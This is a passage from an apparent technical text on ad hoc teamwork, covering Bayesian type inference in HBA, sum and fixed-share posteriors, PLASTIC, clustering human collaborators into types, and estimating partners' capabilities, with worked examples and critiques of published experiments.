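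The box must return the probability of each action rather than make the random choice itself. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) makes this an explicit assumption. Suppose a type plays its favourite of two actions 80% of the time and otherwise picks either one at random. It should return probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the program made the random choice internally, it would usually return 1 and 0, and HBA could then rule out the true type by chance.

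### The belief update

Before play, HBA gives each type $\theta$ a prior probability $P(\theta)$. After each of the partner's actions, it multiplies every type's probability by the probability which that type had given to the action, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. After $t$ actions the belief is

$$P(\theta \mid H_t) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_\tau \mid H_\tau, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_\tau \mid H_\tau, \theta')}$$

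where $H_\tau$ is the history before action $a_\tau$. This is the same Bayes' rule as in inverse planning, with an arbitrary program in place of the softmax model. Its usual name is the *product posterior*. HBA then takes the action with the highest expected long-term payoff under the belief.

For example, suppose a partner comes to a series of junctions. Type A goes left with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3. HBA starts with an even prior, and the partner goes left, left and right.

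| Observed so far | Product for A | Product for B | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Left, left | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Left, left, right | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.67 |

The last entry is 0.128/0.191, or about 0.67. HBA's predicted probability that she will go left at the next junction is the weighted average of the two types' probabilities, 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.64.

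If she is type A, HBA needs about nine moves on average to assign that type 99% probability. It needs more moves when the types are more similar. If type B went left with probability 0.75, HBA would need about 650 moves, but confusing the two types would then have little effect on the forecasts.

When there are several partners, HBA keeps a separate belief about each and multiplies them together. This assumes the partners' types are independent, but their actions can still depend on each other, because each type can react to what the other players have done.

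### When the forecasts become correct

Albrecht and colleagues prove that HBA's forecasts become correct if the partner's type is fixed, the true type is on the list and every type has a positive prior. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a time after which

$$(1-\epsilon)\,P_{\text{HBA}} \;\le\; P_{\text{true}} \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\,P_{\text{HBA}}$$

Here $P_{\text{HBA}}$ and $P_{\text{true}}$ are the forecast and true probabilities that play will continue in a particular way. The statement covers every continuation whose true probability is positive. The proof extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on repeated games to games with states by treating chance as an extra player whose actions are the state transitions.

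The formula needs care when the partner randomises at every step, because each infinite continuation then has probability zero. Kalai and Lehrer's own version is the useful one for such partners, because it deals with sets of continuations, such as all those in which she goes left next.

A positive prior on the true type $\theta^*$ is enough. HBA's forecast of a whole history is the average of the types' forecasts, weighted by the prior, so it is at least $P(\theta^*)$ times the true type's forecast. If we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, HBA's total score can never fall more than $\ln(1/P(\theta^*))$ below the score of someone who knew the type from the start. With ten equally likely types, this bound is about 2.3, however long the game lasts. If HBA's forecasts kept differing from the true probabilities by some fixed amount, the gap in scores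 would on average grow without limit, so the differences must fade.

The same bound shows how much a bad prior can worsen forecasts. Giving the true type a prior of one in a million raises the bound only to 13.8. A prior of zero removes the bound, because no evidence can then raise that type's probability above zero.

### Correct forecasts without the right type

Correct forecasts need not reveal the partner's type, as with the robot that always waits to drill. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two actions, C and D, and a partner who plays C as long as HBA played C in the previous round. If HBA played D, the partner switches to D permanently with probability $\lambda$. The two types have $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

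As long as HBA plays C, the two types behave identically and the belief doesn't change. If HBA plays D once and she switches immediately, the belief in $\lambda = 0.5$ rises from an even prior to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. It then stays there, because both types now play D in every round. HBA's forecasts are perfect from that point on, but it never identifies her type with certainty. If her true $\lambda$ is 0.1, HBA's first D has a one-in-ten chance of leading it to assign a probability of 0.83 to the wrong type.

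The earlier paper *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* argued that HBA would eventually play optimally with a wide class of partners because it would come to know their types. But Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which the paper cites for that step, only guarantees correct forecasts.

Correct forecasts along the path of play don't guarantee the best return either. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the list contains a partner who always cooperates and one who copies the ego agent's last move. An ego agent that cooperates in every round will predict either partner perfectly, but it will earn only 3 points a round from the partner who always cooperates, when it could have earned 5 by defecting.

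Even when HBA knows its partner's type, it can choose badly if it plans too few rounds ahead. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *E-HBA*, describe a partner who cooperates only if the ego agent has cooperated in each of the last four rounds. If HBA knows this from the start but plans only three rounds ahead, it defects, because over those rounds cooperation would earn nothing and defection would earn 1 point a round. It correctly predicts that the partner will defect too, and it keeps earning 1 point a round when steady cooperation would soon earn 3. With the payoffs above, always cooperating beats always defecting only if HBA plans at least seven rounds ahead.

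### Partners who change type during play

The product posterior relies on the partner keeping one type throughout. Albrecht and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise, using an example in which a coin toss before every move decides whether the partner's type is one that always plays action X or one that always plays Y. Once she has played both actions, each type has given probability zero to one of them. The belief is then zero divided by zero, so HBA has no forecast.

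The failure is harder to notice at the junctions. If a coin toss before each move decides whether the partner acts as type A or type B, she goes left 55% of the time. The belief shifts back and forth between the two types for a long time, often coming close to certainty in one of them. It eventually settles on B, which fits a 55% rate of going left slightly better than A does, and HBA becomes almost certain that she goes left only 30% of the time.

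The *sum posterior* repairs this by adding up the probabilities that each type gave to the observed actions, where the product posterior multiplies them:

$$L(H_t \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_\tau \mid H_\tau, \theta)$$

HBA multiplies $L$ by the prior and rescales, as before. If a type gave probability zero to the observed action, its $L$ now stays the same for that step. With the partner who tosses a coin between X and Y, each type's $L$ rises by one in about half of the steps, so the belief in each type approaches the correct value of one half.

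*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* used a version of the sum that gives recent actions more weight. One test was *level-based foraging*, where players walk around a grid and collect food. Each player and each item of food has a level, and players standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. The partner followed one of four hand-written rules, such as heading for the nearest food or the nearest food it could collect alone, and switched rules every 10 to 20 steps. Over 1,000 games, HBA with the weighted sum earned as much per step as a version that was always given the partner's current rule. HBA earned significantly less with the product posterior, even when it used only the partner's nine latest moves.

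In a larger experiment at a public science exhibition in 2012, 186 visitors played the prisoner's dilemma and 241 played rock-paper-scissors. Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA with the weighted sum and 20 against a program that learned action frequencies from scratch. HBA had a short list of simple types for each game, such as copying the other player's last move. The two programs' average payoffs did not differ significantly in either game, but HBA's winning rate in rock-paper-scissors was 54%, against 44% for the other program. In over 28% of prisoner's dilemma games, HBA and the visitor cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other program.

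HBA's beliefs suggest that the visitors changed type about every five rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and every two and a half rounds in rock-paper-scissors. These figures count changes in HBA's best guess from a short list, so a person following one complicated strategy would also appear to keep switching. The experiment compared HBA only with a program without types, so it can't separate the benefit of the list from the benefit of weighting recent actions.

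The sum posterior also has a serious weakness: it can be wrong about a partner who never changes. In Albrecht and colleagues' example, one type always plays X and the other plays X or Y with equal probability. The partner is always the first type, so she plays X every time. At each step the true type's sum grows by 1 and the other's by 0.5, so the beliefs stay at 2/3 and 1/3 forever, although the correct values are 1 and 0. Even after a million Xs in a row, HBA predicts X with probability only 5/6. The product posterior converges to the truth in this example because it halves the second type's weight at every step.

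The junction example has the same problem. After left, left, right, the sums are 1.8 for A and 1.3 for B, so the belief in A is 0.58, compared with 0.67 using the product. If the partner is type A throughout, the belief in A approaches 1 with the product but levels off at 0.64 with the sum.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior does learn the true type distribution if two averages, the *overlap* and the *stochasticity*, go to zero as play continues. The overlap measures how much the types give probability to the same observed actions, and the stochasticity measures how random the types are. In the example with beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3, the overlap is 0.75 and the stochasticity is 0.5. Types that learn can meet the second condition, since learning algorithms usually explore at random early on and less later. To meet the first, they advise designers to avoid similar types, which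 also waste planning time. This advice is reasonable for programs, but types that describe people will often agree on the obvious action.

When types change during play, the result also needs a uniform prior, although the theorem does not list this condition. The sum posterior keeps the prior as a fixed multiplier, so the prior's influence does not fade with more evidence as it can under the product posterior. If the partner tosses a coin between X and Y and HBA starts with probabilities of 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y, its belief will still be close to 0.9 and 0.1 after any number of steps.

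Both rules can also miss correlations between partners' types. Suppose two partners each have type X or type Y, but never the same type. The sum posterior gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, though two of them never occur. A *correlated posterior* keeps one belief over whole combinations and learns the right distribution under the same two conditions. This takes more computation, because four partners with ten possible types each have 10,000 combinations, while separate beliefs need only 40 entries.

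Either rule requires the designer to decide in advance whether the partner is likely to switch types. Another approach is to monitor play for the point at which a teammate changes type. According to *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023), in 2019 Ravula and colleagues proposed a detector that does this.

### How the prior affects what the ego agent earns

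Designers often give every type the same prior because they expect a few observations to correct any mistake. This looks right at the junctions, where a belief in type A that starts at only 0.1 takes about four moves on average to reach 0.5 if she really is type A.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, found that the prior can affect payoffs long after the belief is correct. They used all 78 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. HBA had a list of ten types, always including the true one. It played 100 rounds against a partner with a randomly generated type, and 10,000 rounds against each of two partners that based their actions on statistics of HBA's past actions. HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in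 under 20. Yet different priors led to significantly different long-term payoffs, with every kind of type and partner.

The reason is that the prior determines HBA's first moves, and the partner reacts to them. In the study, a *trigger* partner plays her part of an agreed sequence until HBA deviates, then plays defensively forever. If the prior leads HBA to deviate in the first round, identifying her type in the second round does not help.

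Deeper planning can strengthen or weaken the effect of the prior. With very shallow planning, the types may look alike over the few rounds that HBA considers, so all priors lead to the same first move. Planning a little further ahead reveals differences between the types, and the prior starts to affect the choice. If HBA looks far enough ahead, it can often correct a poor opening and return to better play. Since the computation HBA needs grows exponentially with planning depth, a designer may well be limited to intermediate depths, where the prior affects play.

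The study compared ten ways of computing a prior automatically. Four of them use the formula $P(\theta) \propto \psi(\theta)^{10}$, where $\psi(\theta)$ measures how well the first few rounds would go if the partner had type $\theta$ and HBA responded optimally. The *utility* prior uses HBA's own payoff as the score. If HBA would earn 15 points with one type and 12 with another, the first type gets about nine times the prior probability of the second. In most settings, this prior led to higher payoffs for HBA than a uniform prior did. Using the *partner's* payoff as the score led to higher partner and joint payoffs and fairer outcomes. A prior that favoured a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so the gains do not come merely from concentrating on fewer types.

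These priors are deliberately optimistic. HBA starts by acting as if its partner is of a profitable type, without evidence that she is, and soon detects the error if she is not. This works when early mistakes do little harm, which was apparently common in these games. It is less attractive for a robot whose first mistake could injure someone. The study also does not establish that the pattern holds in larger games, and it did not test partners whose types were missing from the list.

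### Where the types come from

The simplest way to get a list of types is to have an expert write them by hand. A short list can still be useful. In a larger foraging test in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, HBA had the four hand-written rules, but its two partners either saw only part of the grid or were learning programs, and none of their true types was on the list. HBA still completed 83% of the games, compared with 73% to 75% for three programs without types. In the games it completed, HBA earned over twice as much per step as those programs when it used the product posterior, and over three times as much when it used the weighted sum. Six people who played the same games completed all of them and did better than a version of HBA that knew the true types, partly because they planned further ahead.

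The test also showed that adding more types does not always help. A type on the list can be a learner, which estimates the partner's habits from her actions and generalises to situations it treats as similar. Adding two such learners did not significantly improve HBA's results, because the partners who learned had ended up behaving much like two of the hand-written rules.

Writing types by hand is laborious in complex tasks, so the study of priors generated them from the rules of each game. One method produced partners who lead or follow a target sequence of moves, including the trigger type. Two others evolved decision trees and small neural networks over many generations, selecting those that earned high payoffs and differed from one another. These methods need no expert or data. But the experiments drew the partner's true type from the same generator or added it to the list, so they do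 not test whether generated types resemble partners from elsewhere.

The third source is experience with earlier partners. *Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, presents PLASTIC, an algorithm for an ego agent that knows its task and has worked with other teams before. One version, PLASTIC–Model, learns a model of each past team's behaviour and plans with these models during play. The other, PLASTIC–Policy, learns in advance how to play with each past team and then only chooses among the learned policies. Both versions assume that the new teammates resemble some of the old ones and do not learn during play.

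*Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) describes PLASTIC–Policy. For each past team, the ego agent keeps a policy and a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the next state from the most similar recorded situations. After every step, the agent multiplies its belief in each team by $1 - \eta \cdot \text{loss}$, where the loss is larger when the team's model assigned the new state a lower probability. It then uses the policy for the team with the highest belief.

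The number $\eta$ controls how much each observation changes the belief. If the loss is one minus the predicted probability, $\eta = 1$ gives exactly the product posterior. With $\eta = 0.1$, the belief in type A after left, left, right would be 0.51 instead of 0.67. Slow updating is sensible when every model on the list is only approximately right, because one badly predicted move can't eliminate the best model.

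Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC in the *pursuit* task, where four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid. The teammates were 41 programs written by computer science students for two courses that never mentioned ad hoc teamwork. Barrett and colleagues measure the ego agent's advance knowledge of its teammates with a score that is 1 for perfect predictions of their actions, 0 for treating all actions as equally likely, and negative for anything worse. The table gives the scores on a 20-by-20 grid.

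| Teammates | Source of the ego agent's types | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written programs | The same hand-written programs | 0.36 |
| 12 programs from the first course | Hand-written programs | 0.16 |
| 12 programs from the first course | Models learned from student programs | 0.32 |
| 29 programs from the second course | Hand-written programs | 0.10 |
| 29 programs from the second course | Models learned from student programs | 0.30 |
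| 29 programs from the second course | The same, without the current teammates' model | 0.28 |

With the second course's programs, learned models were about three times as informative as hand-written types. Removing the model of the current teammates lowered the score very little. This is good evidence that experience with some partners can carry over to others, though the score measures forecasts, not how quickly the team caught the prey.

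The second task was simulated robot soccer, where the teammates came from seven teams. Six had finished in the top eight of the 2013 RoboCup competition, and the seventh was agent2d, a publicly released program. The ego agent could not see its teammates' actions and had to infer them from where the players ended up. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) later addressed this difficulty with ATPO, an algorithm for an ego agent that sees neither its teammates' actions nor the full state.

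Barrett and colleagues report that PLASTIC adapted quickly to new teammates in both tasks. The teammates were probably somewhat similar already, though the researchers did nothing to make them so. The 29 students in the second course had the same instructions and exercise, and many RoboCup teams build their players on agent2d. Experience with past teammates should help an ego agent less when its new partners have no such common origin.

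## Grouping human users into types

PLASTIC learns a separate model for each past team, but a single human user seldom provides enough examples for a robot to learn a good model of that person. Nikolaidis and colleagues observed that people whose preferences differ in many details still tend to follow one of a few overall strategies. They therefore used an algorithm to sort recordings of several users into groups, and treated each group as a type. The robot then needs only enough examples from a new user to tell which group she resembles.

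### From recordings to a policy

The input is a set of sequences in which human and robot actions alternate. The robot actions must be the ones the user wants. In the drilling task, the worker and the robot therefore swapped roles during training, with the robot placing the screws and the worker drilling them when she thought best.

Each group, or *cluster*, has a transition matrix $\theta_z$, a table with the probability of every action given the action just before it. A sequence $x$ of $l$ actions then has probability

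$$P(x \mid z) = \prod_{j=2}^{l} \theta_z(x_j \mid x_{j-1})$$

To simplify, we can treat all placements as one action and all drillings as another. The probability of drilling after a placement is then 1 in the matrix for "efficient" workers and 1/3 in the matrix for "safe" workers, who drill only after the last of their three placements. If drilling follows each of the three placements in a recording, those steps are 27 times as probable under the efficient matrix.

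The clusters come from an algorithm called *hard expectation-maximisation*:

1. Fill $k$ matrices with random probabilities.
2. Assign each sequence to the cluster that makes it most probable.
3. Recompute each matrix by counting how often one action follows another in the cluster's sequences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no sequence changes cluster.

"Hard" means that each sequence belongs entirely to one cluster, even if it fits two almost equally well. The result depends on the random starting point, so Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times for each $k$.

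More clusters can always fit the recordings at least as well, so fit alone can't determine how many to use. The *Bayesian information criterion* subtracts a penalty for every extra probability that the algorithm has to estimate:

$$\mathrm{BIC}(k) = \ln L - \tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,|A|\,(|A|-1)\,\ln n$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the recordings under the fitted clusters, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $n$ is the number of sequences. The pipeline keeps the $k$ with the highest score. The drilling task has seven actions if we count three placements, three drillings and waiting. With 51 sequences, one more cluster would have to raise $\ln L$ by about 83 to improve the score. Nikolaidis and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 2 to 10, so the procedure could not have put all the workers in a single cluster.

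Inverse reinforcement learning then finds a reward function for each cluster by feature matching, treating the cluster's sequences as if they came from one person. The last step is to plan in a *mixed-observability* Markov decision process, a POMDP that separates the visible part of the state (the workbench) from the hidden part (the user's type). The planner therefore needs a belief only about the type. With two types, this belief is a single number, regardless of how many arrangements of screws and holes there are. The planner computes a single policy for all users.

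A new worker demonstrates the task a few times, and the robot forms its initial belief about her type from the probability of her sequences under each matrix. If her actions during the task reveal her type, the robot can skip the demonstrations and update its belief as she works.

### What the worker studies tested

Eighteen people each demonstrated the drilling task three times, giving 54 sequences. For each person, Nikolaidis and colleagues clustered the sequences of the other 17 and then classified that person. They found the same two types every time, and the classifications agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. As they point out, the two types were far apart, so this was a fairly easy case.

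The researchers also tested whether the robot could cope with workers who departed from their demonstrations. The real workers almost never did, so the researchers simulated it by replacing a growing share of each worker's placements with random ones. They compared their policy with *cross-training*, which learns a model of one user from her own role-swapped demonstrations. The two did about equally well when the simulated worker kept to her demonstrations. As she departed from them more often, cross-training earned less but the clustered model did not, because its reward function was learned from everyone in the cluster and covered more situations. This supports pooling data, but the simulated workers only placed screws in an unexpected order, so the test does not show what would happen if a worker changed her mind about when the robot should drill.

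The hand-finishing task demonstrated how a robot can update its belief while a person works. The robot holds a large box while the person refinishes its two sides. Recordings of six people gave two clusters, left side first and right side first. In the run the paper describes, the worker starts towards the right, and the robot waits. She then moves to the left, and the robot turns the left side towards her once its belief is firm enough.

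Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this task in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015). They learned four clusters from 15 demonstrators, then recruited 36 other people and included 30 of them in the analysis. Each participant worked with the learned policy, a policy based on an expert's hand-written rewards, and a robot commanded by voice. The average times were 103, 111 and 107 seconds respectively, with no statistically significant differences. Times varied much less between people with the learned policy than with voice commands (a standard deviation of 8 seconds against 33), which would help a factory with scheduling. Participants also agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned policy than when they commanded it.

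The experimenters had told each participant where to stand and which side of the box to refinish, so a participant's "type" depended largely on position, and the same person changed type when she moved. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the robot can recognise a user's current needs than it is that people fall into lasting groups.

### How willing a user is to adapt

A robot that always follows its user's preference will do so even when that preference is based on a mistake. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot's sensor has a clear view if the robot faces the door, but a person who doesn't know this may prefer to turn the table the other way. The robot would do better to persuade her, if she is open to persuasion.

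The *Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model* describes the user by a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, her adaptability. She follows one of several *modes*, here the two directions of rotation, and remembers only a fixed number of recent steps. At each step, with probability $\alpha$, she switches to the mode the robot followed most often in those steps. Otherwise she keeps her own. The robot plans with $\alpha$ as the hidden variable, using the same kind of planner as before.

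The planner allows $\alpha$ to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If these values start out equally likely, the robot's average estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.5. Each time the user sees the robot's preference and keeps to her own, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$. The average estimate falls to 0.25 after one refusal and to 0.17 after two. Once the robot is confident enough that she won't adapt, it turns the table her way.

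The robot's inferences depend on how many steps the model assumes users remember. In a pilot with 30 people, the model assumed only one. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched modes at the same moment and then both switched back. The robot mistook the person's return to her original mode for adaptation. Assuming a three-step memory avoided this mistake.

In the main experiment, 69 people carried the table with a simulated robot online. The researchers included only those whose initial choice differed from the robot's. With the adaptive robot, 57% ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% after cross-training. The two groups totalled 46 people, so the difference is about seven people. Some difference was also expected, because cross-training is meant to make the robot follow the user. The trust ratings are more informative. Users rated the adaptive robot's trustworthiness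 no worse than the cross-trained robot's, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale, and they trusted it more than a robot that never switched to the user's choice. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of better team performance and similar trust in two other settings, social navigation and shared control of a robot.

### Matching a strategy during play

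An ego agent that works with people can, as in PLASTIC–Policy, prepare a policy for each type and choose among them during play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes two earlier such systems. In *strategy matching* (2022), Zhao, Simmons and Admoni learned models of the strategies in recorded human play, then repeatedly selected compatible policies during an episode. In 2021, Li and colleagues trained a library of teammates with different roles. Their agent infers a human's strategy from how well each model predicts their actions, then plays the policy that works best with that strategy.

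The 2025 paper's own method, TALENTS, builds its library from simulated play. The researchers first trained a population of agents for a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. They recorded 500 to 700 games between these agents and used the recordings to train a *variational autoencoder*, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses 50 steps of an agent's play into a probability distribution over embeddings of eight numbers, and the decoder uses an embedding and the current situation to predict the agent's next 50 actions. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises distributions far from a standard bell curve, so that nearby embeddings tend to represent similar behaviour.

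*K-means* then divides the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The researchers chose $k$ by silhouette analysis, which measures how much closer each embedding is to its own cluster than to the next nearest one. This gave 11 clusters in one kitchen.

The clusters also supply training partners. In each training game, the program picks a cluster, draws an embedding from it, and lets the decoder play the partner. The ego agent, which knows the cluster during training, is trained by reinforcement learning to play well with that partner. Its network scores each action from the current situation, then adds a learned adjustment for the cluster. The adjustment for an action is the same in every situation, so it can make the ego agent more likely to wash plates with one type of partner, but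 it can't make this depend on the situation. Giving the network the cluster as an ordinary input would allow this, but it worked less well in tests.

### The fixed-share update

With a real partner, the ego agent has to infer the cluster, and she may change strategy halfway through. TALENTS uses the *fixed-share* algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998. Each cluster $c$ has a weight $w_c$, starting at $1/k$. After the partner takes action $b$, to which the cluster's decoder gave probability $p_c(b)$, the weights change in two steps:

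$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\,p_c(b)^{\eta}}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\,p_{c'}(b)^{\eta}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\sigma}{k}$$

The first step is the product posterior update, slowed if $\eta$ is below 1. The second redistributes a share $\sigma$ of the total weight equally among the clusters, so no weight can get close to zero.

Suppose there are two clusters and every action is twice as probable under the partner's current cluster as under the other. After 20 actions from cluster A, the product posterior gives odds of about a million to one for A, and if the partner then switches to B, the odds take another 20 actions to return to even. With $\eta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the weight of A never exceeds about 0.95, and the weight of B overtakes it four actions after the switch.

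TALENTS uses much stronger sharing, with $\sigma = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.2$. Each sharing step shrinks the differences between weights by 40%, so an action from five steps ago has less than a tenth of the influence of the latest one. The ego agent then acts on the cluster with the largest weight, so its choice of cluster depends mostly on the partner's last few steps.

To test the update, the researchers switched the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step could not change its estimate and earned less in the second half.

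### Results with programs and people

The main agent tests used 12 held-out partners, which were programs with varied preferences about kitchen jobs. The table gives average scores and standard errors when all three methods used the same kind of training population. GAMMA also trains with partners from an autoencoder but does not cluster them. The plain best response is a single policy trained with the original population.

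| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 ± 36 | 574 ± 53 | 469 ± 52 |
| Hallway | 643 ± 81 | 513 ± 34 | 454 ± 87 |
| Ring | 648 ± 17 | 388 ± 17 | 640 ± 28 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 ± 9 | 48 ± 3 | 79 ± 9 |

TALENTS did best in the first three kitchens, though its lead over the plain best response in Ring is too small to be meaningful. With two other training populations, it was clearly ahead in Ring as well. In Forced Coordination, where the two players have sharply divided duties, it lost to the plain best response with all three populations. The researchers suspect that many of the generated partners are incompetent. In a kitchen where neither player can make up for the other, a team with such a partner rarely delivers anything, so the ego agent has little reward to learn from. Their training scheme makes this worse by choosing these partners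 more often.

A method can also do well without sorting partners into types. E3T, which trains through self-play and predicts its partner's actions, averaged 549 points in preliminary tests across the kitchens, compared with 606 for TALENTS and 374 for GAMMA.

In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute games, one with each agent, in the Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination kitchen. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Players also rated it above the plain best response for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. The researchers excluded inactive players and careless answers, and their statistics suggest that about 86 people remained in the score comparison and 64 in the survey. This is a good result for an agent trained without human data, but it pools the three kitchens, so it does not show whether people did any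 better with TALENTS in Forced Coordination than the programs did.

### What the regret bound covers

The TALENTS paper also claims that with a truly new partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it met in training. The fixed-share bound does not support this guarantee.

The bound concerns *tracking regret*, the shortfall against the best sequence of clusters with a limited number of switches. With $\eta = 1$, the fixed-share weights are exactly what Bayes' rule gives for a partner who redraws her cluster at random with probability $\sigma$ before each action. The earlier argument about logarithmic scores therefore applies, and the total shortfall is at most $\ln(1/P)$, where $P$ is the prior probability of the best sequence. For a game of 2,400 steps with 11 clusters and one switch, this limit is about 13.5 if $\sigma$ is 1/2,400. If $\sigma$ is 0.4,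 the limit is about 1,090, or 0.45 per step, so the average shortfall is not guaranteed to shrink as the game gets longer. The quoted bound assumes the best possible $\sigma$. It also applies to forecasts that average over the clusters, whereas TALENTS acts on the leading cluster alone.

Even with a better choice of $\sigma$, the claim would not follow, because the loss in the bound measures how badly a cluster predicts the partner's actions, not how much the team earns. Suppose a new partner chops, cooks and plates just like the partners in one cluster but, unlike them, never serves a dish. That cluster predicts nearly everything she does, so the algorithm favours it. If the ego agent has learned to leave serving to such partners, no dish is served and the team scores nothing. A cluster of partners who don't serve might predict her less well overall, yet the response to it would have earned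 points. The claim therefore also needs the assumption that partners who act alike call for the same response, which the algorithm does not ensure.

### When clusters mislead

Small samples miss rare types. If 5% of workers share a preference, a sample of 18 workers will contain none of them about 40% of the time, and a sample of six about 74% of the time. Even if the sample includes one, her three recordings would rarely improve the fit enough to overcome the penalty for an extra cluster. The algorithm would then group her with the safe or the efficient workers, and her recordings would distort that group's reward function.

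Other users fall between the types. For example, a worker might want the robot to start drilling once two screws are in, so her demonstrations show waiting after one placement and drilling after two. The simplified efficient matrix from earlier gives waiting a probability of zero, so the robot becomes certain that she is "safe" and makes her place all three screws first. A belief of one half in each type would not describe her either, because it represents uncertainty about which type she is, and the robot would still plan on the assumption that she is one of them.

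The number of clusters can also matter a good deal. In the kitchen where the silhouette method chose 11 clusters, TALENTS scored 866 with that number, 741 with eight and 725 with 14. It scored 702 with two clusters and 620 with four, which was worse than the 651 it scored with a single cluster, that is, without types. Eleven was the best of the seven values tested, but this is one kitchen, and some of the scores were quite noisy.

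Finally, most clusters apply only to the task they were learned from. A matrix of transitions between placing and drilling doesn't help a robot decide how to hold a box, so each new task needs new recordings. Adaptability seems to carry over better between tasks. In a follow-up study of 58 people by Nikolaidis and colleagues, those who had refused to adapt when carrying the table were also less likely to give way to a robot in a corridor.

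### What a partner is able to do

People also carry their abilities from one task to the next. If a user leaves a heavy box for the robot, she may be following a plan or unable to lift it, and only the second explanation helps the robot predict what she will do in later tasks. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether she can pick things up in the kitchen. If she lacks a capability that an action requires, the action has no effect.

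Their method, CE-CM, needs no recordings of earlier users. After each task, the ego agent draws 500 random capability lists and plans how a team with each list would have done the task. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. The share of kept lists that contain a capability becomes the estimated probability that the partner has it, and the ego agent uses these estimates to divide up the next task. This is a form of approximate Bayesian computation, which uses simulation and comparison instead of calculating a likelihood.

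In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the ego agent's estimates of what its partner could do were nearly perfect after five tasks. The simulated partner could overrule the ego agent's actions, and at the start she overruled about 75% of them. By the end, a fairly able partner overruled less than 30% and a very limited one less than 5%. In Overcooked, with ten capabilities, the ego agent still got about a fifth of them wrong after five tasks. It gave the partner fewer jobs she could not do, but two of the three kinds of partner overruled it about as often as before. Many plans work equally well in that game, so knowing the partner's capabilities is not enough to predict which plan she will choose.

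The same problem affects the estimates. CE-CM compares each list with a single plan, so a person who chose another sensible plan will appear to have different abilities. A variant called CE-CM-Div compares the person's behaviour with up to 50 varied plans for each list. Tisnikar and colleagues tested both methods on 225 recorded games played by 15 people under three sets of restrictions on what they could do. The variant got 29%, 39% and 27% of the capabilities wrong for the three sets, compared with 49%, 75% and 46% for the original.

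That is a large improvement over CE-CM, but the comparison omits a simple baseline, which is to assume that the partner can do everything. The first and third sets of restrictions each removed three of the ten capabilities, so this assumption would have been wrong about 30% of them. On human data, the better method is therefore barely more accurate than the baseline in those two cases. The method also assumes that the partner knows both agents' abilities and corrects the ego agent when its actions conflict with her plan, and that the designer has listed the capabilities for the domain. The estimates carry over between recipes and kitchens, but an ego agent that moved from the Overcooked kitchens to the household would need a new list and would have to start estimating again.

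## Learning a compact representation of a partner's policy

A list of capabilities or a hand-written list of types covers only the differences between partners that its designer thought of. With an embedding, the designer doesn't have to name the differences. An embedding may have as few as two numbers or more than a hundred, and because these can vary continuously, a worker who falls between "safe" and "efficient" can have her own embedding. The designer still has to choose what the network learns to predict, and this choice largely determines which differences the embedding keeps.

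### The common design

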